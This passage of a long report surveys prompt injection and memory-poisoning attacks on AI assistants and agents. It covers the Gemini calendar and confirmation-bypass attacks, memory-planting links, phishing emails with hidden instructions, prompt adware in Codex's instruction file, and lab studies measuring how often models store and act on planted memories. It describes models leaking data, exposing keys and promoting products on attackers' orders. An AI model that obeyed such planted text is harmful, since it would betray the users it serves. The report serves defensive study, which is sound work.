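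In January 2026 the company Miggo Security disclosed a Gemini leak that did not depend on an outside web address, so a filter for suspicious links would not catch it. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) traces the leak to text in the description of a calendar invitation, which Gemini reads to answer routine questions about a user's schedule. *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (Çıtak, 2026) explains that the private details leaked through a new calendar event that Gemini created. Asking the user to confirm the event before creating it might have helped, if the request showed the event's contents and who could see them. Google has since addressed the flaw.

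### Saying yes to the wrong question

Yair's follow-up, *Gemini's Secret Affair*, is the best public test of Google's confirmations. Published by the security company SafeBreach on June 3, 2026, it describes attacks delivered through phone notifications. Gemini on Android can read these aloud, so anyone able to send the victim a text or WhatsApp message could get words into the conversation.

Google's new defences worked at first, and Gemini refused every time Yair tried the original form of delayed tool invocation. He deduced from further trials that the software was probably comparing the user's last message with Gemini's last output, to see whether a "yes" made sense as permission for the action. A "yes" was enough to open the window only if Gemini had just asked about opening it.

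This improved on checking who spoke last because it tied the reply to a question, but planted text could influence what Gemini asked. Yair got Gemini to ask permission for the action in a form that the user would not take in, alongside a harmless question that the user would answer. The software then found a request for permission followed by a "yes", although the user had meant to answer only the harmless question.

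Voice made this easier because Gemini opens the microphone after asking a question, and a person who is driving hears the answer without looking at the screen. With this technique Yair controlled home devices and started a Zoom video stream, much as in the earlier study. He also got Gemini to save a false name for the user to its long-term memory and to create a scheduled action that would read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m., both of which the team had failed to do before. According to SafeBreach, Gemini's memory is shared across the user's account, so a message received on a phone could affect the same person's tablet, computer and smart speaker.

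The scheduled action is arguably more worrying than the false name, because a single misunderstood word set up a routine that would run every day. The user will probably notice a false name the next time Gemini uses it.

SafeBreach reported the attacks on August 17, 2025, and Google confirmed on November 14 that improvements to its classifier had stopped them. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the technique against real victims.

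The speed of the bypass casts doubt on one estimate in the original paper. Nassi and colleagues had calculated that a set of five safeguards would make all the attacks "unlikely" and leave no risk above medium. In their scoring, likelihood would fall to

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

which is just under the limit of 1.2. They reached this by assuming that an attacker would then need advanced AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months to prepare. Google's safeguards were not identical to the five in the paper, so the comparison is loose. Even so, Yair worked out the weak point by trial and error, and reported it less than six months after the team's first disclosure.

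### When confirmation helps

Confirmation is useful only if the user understands what they are being asked to approve. In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, Gemini lists the three it has found, and the user approves. Confirmation works here because the user started the task and can see exactly which events will be deleted.

Yair's victims would presumably have refused if Gemini had asked them plainly whether to open a window or to remember them by someone else's name. The fault was therefore in how Gemini obtained approval, and a clearer procedure could have prevented it. The software, rather than the model, could write the question in fixed wording in the user's language, state the exact memory or schedule to be saved, and accept only a button press or a spoken phrase that names the action. Planted text could then still cause the question to appear,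 but could not disguise it. Google's announced fix was a better classifier, which makes such attacks less likely to succeed but does not change what counts as a "yes".

A clear question also has limits. Dana would notice a request to save the wrong hotel as her favourite, but she might approve a vague one about "updating preferences". The same problem will arise in attacks that exploit answers to an assistant's clarifying questions.

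Some of the other measures in *Invitation Is All You Need!* require less from the user. One is a rule that stops Gemini from changing saved information after it has used a tool that brings in outside data. Another is to run a request twice, with and without the outside text, and to step in if the resulting actions differ. The second would take much more computation, and it could raise false alarms because people often ask an assistant to read something so that it will act on the contents. For anything that gets through, the paper recommends a countdown with a cancel button and an easy way to undo the action. These work better for opening a window than for saving a memory, which may cause harm long after the countdown has ended.

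Google has since built a more general check, called semantic governance policies, for companies that create their own agents. It entered preview on November 20, 2026. A second model acts as a judge and can block a tool call before it runs (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*). By default, the judge compares each call with the user's original request (Faisal, 2026, *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action*). That should catch an agent that opens a window after a question about the calendar. But the judge also considers the conversation so far, which can include a "yes" to a question the user never understood. The check also doesn't protect people using the ordinary Gemini app, since Google has released it only for agents built on its cloud platform.

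## Marketing links and phishing emails written for the assistant

Researchers developed the attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini and mostly tested them on their own accounts. During 2026, security companies published evidence that other people were using similar methods for gain. In the first study, published in February, Microsoft's security researchers reported that ordinary businesses looking for customers were hiding requests to change an assistant's memory behind website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". They named the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

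### Buttons that ask for a place in memory

The method uses links that open an assistant's website with a prompt already entered. Most major assistants support such links, which contain the prompt in their address. A blog can use one honestly to give readers a quick summary of an article. In the cases Microsoft found, the prompt also included an instruction to remember the company as a trustworthy source or to recommend it in future.

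Suppose Dana clicks one of these buttons on a travel company's article about Leeds. She gets the summary she wanted, and her assistant may also save a note that the travel company is an authority on hotels. When she asks for a hotel a month later, she has probably forgotten the article.

Unlike the hostile documents and emails in earlier attacks, the words in the link become the request itself (q, in the notation of Pulipaka and colleagues), and the model cannot distinguish them from text Dana typed. Rehberger's rule for outside content would help only if the software also counted a pre-filled prompt as outside content.

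Dana could catch the extra instruction if the assistant filled in the prompt and waited for her to send it. But according to Microsoft, the prompts behind these buttons ran automatically after the click. Users can see the full address by holding the pointer over the button, but few people check it when the button is meant to save them reading.

### Fifty attempts and an unknown number of successes

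Over 60 days, the researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services, software, marketing and recipes. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts only instructed the assistant to treat a site as a good source, while the most aggressive put whole passages of marketing copy into memory.

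Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, including a code package and website plugins, whose makers promote them as a way to build a presence in AI memory. These shared tools help explain why such different businesses used similar wording. Some site owners may have installed a plugin as they would any other marketing tool, without thinking of it as an attack.

Microsoft counted attempts. It doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how often an assistant saved the requested note, or whether a saved note ever changed a recommendation. In a demonstration, an assistant did save an invented website to its memories, so the method can work. But Microsoft also found that how well it worked varied between assistants and over time. Researchers have since measured in the laboratory how often assistants store and use commercial memories.

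The harms in Microsoft's post are also invented examples. In one, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider because of a button clicked weeks before. Microsoft then says this is not a thought experiment, but its evidence shows only that companies tried to plant such recommendations, and it identifies no purchase that resulted. Columbia Journalism Review is more careful, saying that companies "had tried" this.

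The count is also a poor guide to how common the practice is. The researchers looked at links in email, so they would have missed a button on a web page if nobody emailed its link. They also don't say how many links they examined, so readers can't work out what share carried a request to remember something. Thirty-one companies is weak evidence for Microsoft's suggestion that the technique is already widespread, although free plugins make it easy for more companies to adopt it.

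Microsoft's warning about user comments deserves more attention than its hypothetical disasters. Many of the sites had comment sections or forums, and an assistant that has learned to trust a whole site may give extra weight to whatever strangers write there, including hostile instructions. A company that only wanted more visitors could make its readers' assistants easier for somebody else to attack. Microsoft did not test this, but Tenable has shown that blog comments can be used to attack ChatGPT.

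### What Copilot does about it

Microsoft lists four kinds of protection for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work, and for its Azure AI services. Filters block known patterns of prompt injection. The software tries to keep the user's instructions separate from outside content. Users can see and control their saved memories, and Microsoft monitors for new kinds of attack.

The filters could plausibly catch prompts from a popular plugin, since many sites will use nearly the same words, but a company can reword its own prompt. Separating instructions from content seems better suited to a hostile email than to a link, because the link's text arrives where the user's instructions belong. Microsoft reports that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours in Copilot, which is encouraging. But it gives no success rates for any of the protections it lists, and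 the list does not include asking the user before Copilot saves a memory.

Copilot's settings let users read their saved memories, delete individual entries or switch the feature off. Microsoft suggests clearing the memory periodically, particularly after clicking a questionable link. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and provide references. This is easy to do, but an assistant can probably give good reasons for recommending a decent product without mentioning the saved memory that made it consider that product first.

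Microsoft published searches that company security teams can run in Defender, its security product. The searches find links that open an AI assistant with a pre-filled prompt containing words associated with memory, and can show which employees clicked them. A team would still have to check the memory of each employee's assistant to learn whether anything was saved.

Researchers found another weakness, called CoSnitch, in Copilot Personal, the consumer version, that concerned prompts running without any interaction from the user, not even a click. They reported it in December 2025, and the patches came out on August 18, 2026. The Hacker News reports that the researchers found no evidence of real attacks that used it.

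### Emails with two readers

On October 7, 2026, the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both recipients and their assistants. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the recipient got a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message. Security software has trouble inspecting such attachments, and opening this one would lead to stolen credentials or malicious software. The same email contained hidden instructions that could make an assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent. If the recipient ignored the email, the assistant's summary might send them back to it.

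The sample looked like an internal email. Its sender and recipient addresses were the same, and it came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on a sender's reputation.

Barracuda's example shows that an assistant that only writes summaries can still influence a person who has more power than it does. David C's advice to limit what a confused model can do would seem to favour such an assistant, since it has few powers to misuse, but limiting its powers doesn't remove this risk. In an invoice email that Barracuda also describes, hidden text told the assistant to add a change of a supplier's payment details to the user's priority actions. The employee would then make the payment. If Dana's routine summarised that email at seven in the morning, the false task would appear in her briefing alongside her real ones.

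The hidden text in these emails had to influence only one summary, so the attack did not need persistent memory. This makes it simpler than planting a note and hoping the assistant recalls it. The text's effect could last longer in an assistant that builds memories from a user's mailbox, but Mascellino's account of the campaign does not mention memory.

Some criminals are clearly writing for assistants, but no outsider has shown how often this works, and Microsoft's evidence has the same gap. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no case in which an assistant obeyed the hidden text or an employee sent money. In *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, Arntz (2026) notes that the text may never reach the model, depending on how the tool extracts and prepares the email.

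By that autumn, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. Hidden text in phishing emails can also be aimed at security filters rather than assistants. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) records a much larger Barracuda finding, in which attackers added hidden, harmless text to make their emails look innocent to these filters. The figure of one million is weak evidence about prompt injection, although the two techniques are easy to confuse.

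Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found hidden text in a page advertising a scam. The text was intended to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Unit 42 believed this was the first reported real-world attempt to get past an AI advertising reviewer in this way.

Barracuda recommends removing hidden elements and invisible characters before an email reaches the model, checking the assistant's output, and requiring a person to approve payments and changes to suppliers' details. Removing hidden text has an advantage over most filters because the software doesn't have to interpret the text. It only has to give the model roughly what the person can see. But Apollo Raines, a software developer whom Arntz quotes, calls this an arms race because each new way of encoding text creates another vulnerability. Removing hidden text also doesn't stop an email whose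 visible text is misleading, such as the false restructuring notice that outside researchers reported to OpenAI.

Human approval of payments is the stronger protection, provided that the person approving them checks the new bank details with the supplier. Approval adds no protection if an employee accepts the change because the assistant listed it as urgent.

### An advertisement in the instruction file

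In November, the security company Check Point published a case that began with installed software rather than an email or a web page. The software, Haiou, is a free bundle for jailbreaking Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) explains that Haiou also changed the file of general instructions that Codex loads. A user's ordinary greeting could then bring up an advertisement for a gateway, a service that passes requests from an application to a language model. Check Point calls this "prompt adware", after the older programs that fill a computer with unwanted advertisements.

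An instruction file persists like the notes an assistant saves to memory, but it is easier to exploit. Haiou's installer stored the instruction in the file, and Codex loads that file automatically, so the attack depended only on whether the model would follow the instruction. The instruction also had more authority than a line in an email, because users put orders they want the agent to follow in that file.

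The model can still refuse. Check Point found signs that Haiou's developer had experimented with Claude Code. In Check Point's test, Claude Code recognised the attempted prompt injection and declined to follow it. Drimel does not say how many times the test was run.

The evidence of distribution is better here than in Barracuda's case. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026), Haiou appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on July 10, 2026. By early November, users had bookmarked it 403 times and copied it to their own accounts 77 times. Codex-X, a Chinese tool for configuring Codex, also included it. These figures don't count installations, and people can bookmark a project without running it. Check Point thinks the developer probably gave the jailbreak away to attract customers to the paid gateway. That makes commercial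 sense because OpenAI doesn't officially offer Codex in mainland China, so people there may want another way to reach it.

Check Point did not see Haiou steal anything and has no indication that the gateway is malicious. It is concerned that the same kind of file could contain instructions for an agent to favour a product in technical advice or send out a company's code. Over a year earlier, Huang (2025) had described a similar attack, in which someone hijacks a third-party service and adds promotional instructions to the prompts that pass through it.

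All three companies sell protection against these threats. Microsoft's searches run in its own security product. ITWeb's *Barracuda launches integrated e-mail protection for AI-era protection* (2026), a distributor's press release, appeared six days before Barracuda's findings. Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (2026) presents Haiou as a new security risk for businesses, and the company sells protection for AI agents. These commercial interests are a reason to doubt the companies' broad claims about danger more than their descriptions of what they found. Microsoft's admission that results varied and Check Point's that it saw no theft are easier to believe because they weaken the sales pitch.

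### When a recommendation counts as an attack

Software can block an order to send Dana's emails to a stranger without finding out where the order came from, because she would never want that. But Dana might well have asked for a note saying that she trusts a certain travel company, and a planted note could be identical word for word. The software would then have to find out where the note came from to tell whether it was planted.

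A link can make even the source of an instruction unclear. Dana clicked the button voluntarily, and the company could argue that she could have read the full prompt. But she agreed only to a summary, and the button carried no notice that clicking it might change her assistant's later advice. Microsoft's comparison with adware is fair on this point, since adware and these links both work without the user's informed consent.

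The harm from a biased recommendation is also harder to establish than the harm from stolen data, which is a loss as soon as the data leaves. Dana may still end up at a good hotel, and showing that she lost anything would require knowing what the assistant would otherwise have recommended. The stakes are higher for a health or finance site, but the harm is hard to prove for the same reason.

Commercial influence is a normal part of some assistants. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) note in *Monetizing Intelligence* that OpenAI launched advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026, the month of Microsoft's study, and that the advertising was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. Microsoft also has advertising formats for Copilot. A rule against favouring a company for commercial reasons would therefore also apply to some of the assistant makers' own business. A proper advertisement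 differs from a planted memory in that the user can recognise it as an advertisement, whereas the planted memory appears as the assistant's own opinion.

A security team that sees an assistant push an expensive product can't conclude from this alone that someone has tampered with its memory, because models can do this without tampering. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in situations where the company's interest conflicted with the user's, and most models put the company first in many of those situations. Grok 4.1 Fast, for instance, recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much. Newer models may do better.

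Some manipulation involves no instructions to the assistant. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) recounts how China Central Television exposed firms in March 2026 that planted fake reviews online and could get an invented brand into Chinese AI assistants' top recommendations within hours. This is fraud, but it isn't prompt injection, because the assistants were doing their ordinary job with false evidence. A filter that looks for commands would not catch the fake reviews.

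For memory, at least, the software can handle a preference without deciding whether it is hostile. It could treat the text in a link as coming from the site that supplied the link, and ask Dana before saving anything from it. It could also store the note as the travel company's claim, with the date and page, rather than as Dana's preference. She could still choose to trust the company. The drawback of asking is that Dana has to answer one more question when all she wanted was a summary.

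## Measuring how often a false memory is stored, recalled and acted on

Microsoft did not report how often assistants saved the planted memories or changed a recommendation because of them. In *Hidden in Memory*, a laboratory study published in May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues planted false memories in assistants built on six models and measured separately how often the assistants stored, recalled and acted on them. Most of the models stored false memories readily, and the memories affected the assistants' behavior mainly when the user later asked about a related subject. Other researchers have reported both higher and lower risks, largely because they tested different attackers, memories and tasks.

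### Storing

Each of the 700 tests paired an ordinary document with a false memory that an attacker might want to plant. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings, computer code and financial transcripts. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned behaviour in conversation, such as a brand preference, a political view or a personal detail. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as sabotaging a task or sending data to an outsider. A test counted as a success only if another language model judged that the saved note kept the attacker's meaning.

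Each assistant ran in two versions. In one, the model saved its own memories, and in the other, a memory manager saved them. The manager read the user's request and the assistant's answer but never the document, so it could save a false claim from the document only if the assistant repeated it in the answer. If Dana's assistant worked this way, the rival hotel's claim would have to appear in the summary of her email before the manager could save it.

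The table shows the percentage of false memories stored, with no added defences.

| Model | Behaviour, model saves | Behaviour, manager saves | Action, model saves | Action, manager saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
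| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false memory about behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored about two thirds of them when it controlled its own memory, but only 6.5% of those meant to cause an action. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models more alert to an instruction to steal data than to a statement that looks like an ordinary preference. Commercial preferences were among the easiest memories to plant. Across all runs in which models saved their own memories, with or without defences, GPT-5.4 stored 42.7% of the commercial memories and 35.4% of the false personal details. A false hotel preference is therefore one of the false memories more likely to be stored.

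When Sonnet saved nothing, it openly refused and told the user why in 42% of behaviour cases and 61% of action cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 2% or fewer, and usually just answered the question. Both responses keep the false memory from being stored, but the user learns that the document is hostile only if the model openly refuses.

These rates also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers gave it instructions and document formats like those of Claude or Gemini. The choice of memory manager mattered even more. When the researchers gave the same conversations to five inexpensive managers, the share of false memories saved ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The main experiment used Flash-Lite, so the rates in the table's manager columns are probably higher than they would have been with a stricter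 manager.

### Recall and use

For the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues took 400 of the false memories and started new conversations without the original documents. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory. A small language model picked which notes to recall from a collection containing the false memory and genuine notes. It recalled the false memory for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones.

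To measure use, the researchers put the false memory in the context window every time and checked whether it changed the result. In conversations on a related subject, the rate ranged from 42% for GPT-5.4 to 85% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In related agent tasks, run in a simulated OpenClaw environment, it ranged from 60% for Sonnet 4.6 to 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sonnet was much better at refusing to store a false memory than at ignoring one already in its notes. This may be because a recalled note looks like background about the user, and the model can follow it while still appearing to do what the user asked.

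False memories had much less effect on unrelated requests. They changed at most 6% of conversations and between 6% and 17% of agent tasks. At the rates for agent tasks, an assistant that loads every note into the context window and performs dozens of tasks a week could act on a false memory several times without the user ever raising the subject.

The study's best-known result, a range of 60% to 89%, is how often assistants used a false memory in related agent tasks once it was already in the context window. Pulipaka and colleagues describe it correctly in their abstract, but in their introduction they call it the rate at which assistants retrieve the memories. *Compaction Laundering* (2026), a later paper on programming agents, lists it simply as "60–89% success". A reader could easily misread this as meaning that most attempts to poison an assistant's memory end in a harmful action.

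### From separate rates to overall risk

Because an attack has to succeed at all three stages, a high rate at one can hide a low rate at another. Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5% of the action memories, the recall model picked 94% of them for related requests, and Sonnet acted on 60% of those in its context window:

0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.037

The overall chance is about 4%, not 60%. Multiplying the rates for each stage gives only an estimate, because the researchers measured the stages on different samples and a memory that is easy to store may not be equally easy to use.

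Pulipaka and colleagues therefore calculated end-to-end rates. For related requests, the attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of behaviour tests and 3.0% to 66.0% of action tests, depending on the model. For unrelated requests, the highest rates were 1.0% in behaviour tests and 5.0% in action tests. These are the study's best figures for comparing models, and they show that a model that resists storing false memories can protect a user even if it is fairly likely to be influenced by those it does store.

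These test results don't measure the risk to an ordinary user, because every test began with the assistant reading a hostile document, and nobody has measured how often that happens in normal use. But if a user books hotels every month, a stored false preference could affect any of those bookings, so the risk over a year could be well above the rate for a single request.

The researchers also tried some attacks by hand in the companies' own web apps. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 24 and Kimi K2.6 in 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so Sonnet's high rate here doesn't contradict its low rates in the table. The tests are good evidence that the problem exists in real products, but they don't show how often a typical attack would work there. They also covered only whether the memory was stored,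 not whether it was later recalled or acted on.

### Memory files that are hard to overwrite

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, July 2026) reports a more reassuring result about storing false memories. The researchers studied Claude Code and Codex, which keep persistent memory in plain text files. Some of these files load automatically at the start of every session, and the agent opens others when they seem relevant. The researchers found it difficult to get either agent to overwrite its memory files by showing it hostile text from outside.

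This finding rests on preliminary attempts, and Gadgil and colleagues report no success rate for them. For the main experiment, they put the hostile text directly into the files, as a real user might by copying a set of instructions from an online forum. They then gave the agent an ordinary request from an imaginary software engineer and tested whether it would write code that exposed the user's private login key, install a package with known security flaws, or recommend a particular credit card.

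| Model (agent) | Exposed the key | Installed the package | Recommended the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Claude Code) | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex) | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials. When the researchers repeated the login-key test on Haiku as part of a longer sequence, the first-session rate was 60% instead of 80%, so differences of that size may be due to chance. The columns aren't directly comparable because the researchers put each instruction in a different file. Some contrasts are still too large to dismiss. Opus refused to expose the key in every trial but installed the flawed package in nine out of ten, presumably because installing a package is a normal part of programming.

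GPT-5.2 scored zero for the package but still accepted the instruction as legitimate, telling the user to carry it out instead of doing so itself. In one case, while tidying up, it also copied the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace, which loads automatically, and so gave a stranger's text more authority.

Refusing an instruction did not necessarily remove it. In the ten longer sequences, Opus never exposed the key, but the hostile text was still in the file at the end of each. For the credit card instruction, Opus usually warned the user and offered to delete the text, then left it in place while waiting for an answer. Such caution about editing a user's files is reasonable, but it leaves the instruction where a weaker model might follow it, and Gadgil and colleagues note that people switch to cheaper models when they approach a usage limit.

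An attack can also last through the code it leaves in a project, as Haiku's results show. Haiku exposed the key 60% of the time in the first session and 100% of the time in a later one. By then the project already contained a file with the harmful code, which made the same code look normal. Cleaning the memory file would not have removed that code from the project.

A poisoned memory file does not always have such a clear effect. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Ruhr University Bochum, October 2026) covers 36 programming tasks and includes Claude Code with the newer Sonnet 5.5. Malicious memory files changed the share of secure code by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. The results may differ because Gadgil and colleagues looked for one specific action that the file requested, whereas the Bochum study measured the overall security of the code,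 which can be poor without any attack.

### Emails that got into memory anyway

Another July study seems to contradict the finding that outside text rarely gets into memory. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a real mail server to send hostile emails to personal agents whose inboxes also contained harmless messages. An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored a false fact or preference, gave no sign of this in its reply, and later behaved differently because of it. The attacker could send only one email and got no feedback from the target agent, but could practise on a similar agent beforehand.

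In Zhang and colleagues' 56 test cases, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% of the time on an agent built with Claude Code's developer kit and Sonnet 4.6. With so few cases, the Sonnet figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Pulipaka and colleagues found that Sonnet stored 64.2% of behaviour memories and 6.5% of action memories. The 64.2% is the fairer comparison, because Zhang and colleagues also planted facts and preferences. Even against that figure, 71.4% is surprisingly high, since it counts only attacks that stayed hidden and changed a later answer.

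*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (September 2026) also reports that outside content often got into persistent memory, with average injection rates of 73.7% on OpenClaw and 66.9% on Claude Code. These results make it hard to argue that Claude Code's memory is generally safe from outside text.

Differences in effort and target may partly explain why the studies' results differ. Gadgil and colleagues made some early attempts and moved on, while Zhang and colleagues built an attacker specifically for this task. The files in *Bad Memory* mostly held rules and preferences that a user had written or approved, and Gadgil and colleagues suspect that the agents treated them as privileged. A personal agent that handles email has more reason to save what it reads, because its work includes remembering facts from messages. In the agents that *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) examines,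 the software also stores whatever the model selects without inspecting it. According to *Compaction Laundering*, attacks in that June study wrote to memory about half the time.

### Stealing data long after the email

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), the May study of data theft, found some of the highest rates. It tested a simulated email assistant that read one hostile message and then went through up to 100 harmless sessions before the user mentioned something private about money, health, tax, a legal case or their identity. The attack succeeded if the assistant then emailed the attacker all the personal details in the user's message.

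After 100 harmless sessions, the attack worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of memory. On GPT-5-mini, the success rate ranged from 15%, when the assistant kept an explicit list of notes, to 85% with Mem0. Without any persistent memory, the rates were 5% and 0%. The attack clearly did not weaken over time, but the exact percentages are less certain than they look because the order of the harmless sessions made a large difference for two of the four memory types.

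Pulipaka and colleagues, in contrast, found that instructions to steal data were among the hardest to plant. They used the same general attack on every document and model, whereas Das and colleagues tuned theirs to each topic and type of memory, and their attacker knew the assistant's instructions and tools. Tuning seems to explain much of the gap. When Das and colleagues tried the emails written for GPT-5-mini on the larger GPT-5, the attack's success rate with Mem0 fell from 85% to 0%, though it was still 70% with a memory that searched past conversations.

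How realistic that attacker is depends on the product. Das and colleagues argue that someone could copy a public assistant and practise on the copy. This is plausible for widely used or open-source software, but less so for an assistant with private instructions that change often. The simulated assistant could also send email without approval, whereas many real assistants ask first.

One defence in the study stopped every attack. The software recorded which notes came from sessions where the assistant had read outside email, and it blocked the assistant from sending anything once it had recalled such a note. This limits the assistant's authority based on the provenance of its notes, and it doesn't depend on the model detecting anything wrong. It was a severe limitation for an email assistant, which could no longer read a message and send a reply in the same session.

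### Whether genuine memories help

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (January 2026) found that an attack on an agent's memory worked far less often when the memory already held genuine entries. They tested an agent that answers questions about hospital records and shares one memory among all its users. The attacker was an ordinary user who tried to make the agent confuse one patient with another. With an empty memory, the attack worked 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. With six genuine memories already in place, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

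The agent recalled only the three entries that most resembled the question. Some of these were genuine entries about the patient, so it recalled the false ones less often. When the researchers let the agent recall ten entries, the attack's success rate rose again, to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system would be much harder to attack because it would contain far more records.

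Pulipaka and colleagues found instead that existing memories had little effect in most of their tests. But the two groups measured different stages. Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether genuine memories stopped the assistant from storing a false one, and there is no obvious reason why they would. In the January experiment, genuine memories helped mostly after the false one was stored, when the assistant could recall true entries in its place.

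Das and colleagues' results show that a full memory isn't enough by itself to prevent the attack. Their assistant went through 100 harmless sessions before the attack succeeded, but none of those sessions dealt with the sensitive subject. Genuine memories probably help only if they are about the same thing as the false one. For example, a clear note about the Station Hotel might protect Dana's hotel booking even though a hundred notes about spreadsheets would not.

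*Bad Memory* provides some support for this. Haiku and Opus both pointed out that the planted credit-card rule contradicted the user's existing preference for neutral advice. But Gadgil and colleagues warn that a model may invent such an explanation afterwards, and GPT-5.5 recommended the card anyway. The January evidence is also limited, since it involves one pair of patients, six genuine memories and two small models that were already old.

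### What newer models do

In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) ran a more recent test, in late November 2026. An imaginary office assistant handled payments, contacts and reports over 60 sessions. For each model, outside documents contained 150 planted items, which were either false details or standing instructions. The "no defence" column in the table shows how often a planted item led to a wrong action. For the other two columns, Motwani's software labelled each note as trusted or untrusted. For the last column, it also stopped untrusted notes from starting an action without the user's approval.

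| Model | Stored | No defence | Labels shown to the model | Labels enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Comparing these rates with those from May does not show that newer models have mostly solved the problem, because Motwani used fixed, simple texts that did not adapt to any model, and calls the results a lower bound. Attack quality can matter more than the age of the model. In the May study, GPT-5.5 stored 4.2% of false memories about behaviour when tested with a simple attack from earlier work, and 99.8% with the stronger one.

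The wording of the planted items clearly affected how often models saved them. The five models other than Llama saved something from documents that gave blunt orders in only 34 of 290 cases. When a document merely stated a false detail, the number saved ranged from 5 out of 50 for Haiku to 37 out of 50 for Luna. This fits OpenAI's observation that detecting a subtle injection amounts to detecting a lie. For example, a model can't tell from the text alone whether a supplier has really changed its bank account.

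Motwani's results also support the idea that genuine memories help protect against false ones. With Sonnet 5.5, 86% of planted details later caused a wrong action when the user had never supplied the real one, compared with 42% when they contradicted something the user had said. With Luna, the rates were 72% and 20%. Dana's note about the Station Hotel would therefore give her some protection, but with a failure rate as high as 42%, she couldn't rely on it.

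*MemoryDojo* (November 2026), a benchmark, gives further evidence that recalling a false memory is not the same as acting on it. With the Letta memory system, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled the planted text in every later task but behaved as the attacker wanted in only 15% of them. GPT-5.6 Luna recalled the text in 72% of tasks and followed the attacker's aim in 46%. Measuring only recall would therefore wrongly suggest that GLM-5.3-Flash was the more vulnerable of the two.

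None of these experiments included the newest flagship models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon. Their stronger resistance to ordinary prompt injection may extend to attacks on memory, but nobody has published a test of this.

When shown where a note came from, four of the models in Motwani's tests (Luna, Gemini, Sonnet and Haiku) seldom or never acted on a detail labelled untrusted, and asked the user instead. Terra acted on such details in 145 of the 214 cases where it had no better one to use, and Llama nearly always did. A label works only if the model follows it, which is a good reason to have the software enforce the rule against acting on untrusted details.

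Even when nobody is attacking, enforcement reduces the share of requests that the assistant completes correctly without involving the user, because honest suppliers also send new details by email. That share fell to 86% for every model, from between 89% and 100%. The protection also depends on what the user approves. Motwani's simulated user normally accepted one bad request in ten. When the rate rose to one in two, attacks succeeded 15% of the time on Llama and 4% on Terra, but never on Sonnet, Gemini or Haiku, because those models did not propose using the false details.

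## Routines that run unwatched: OpenClaw and Claude Code

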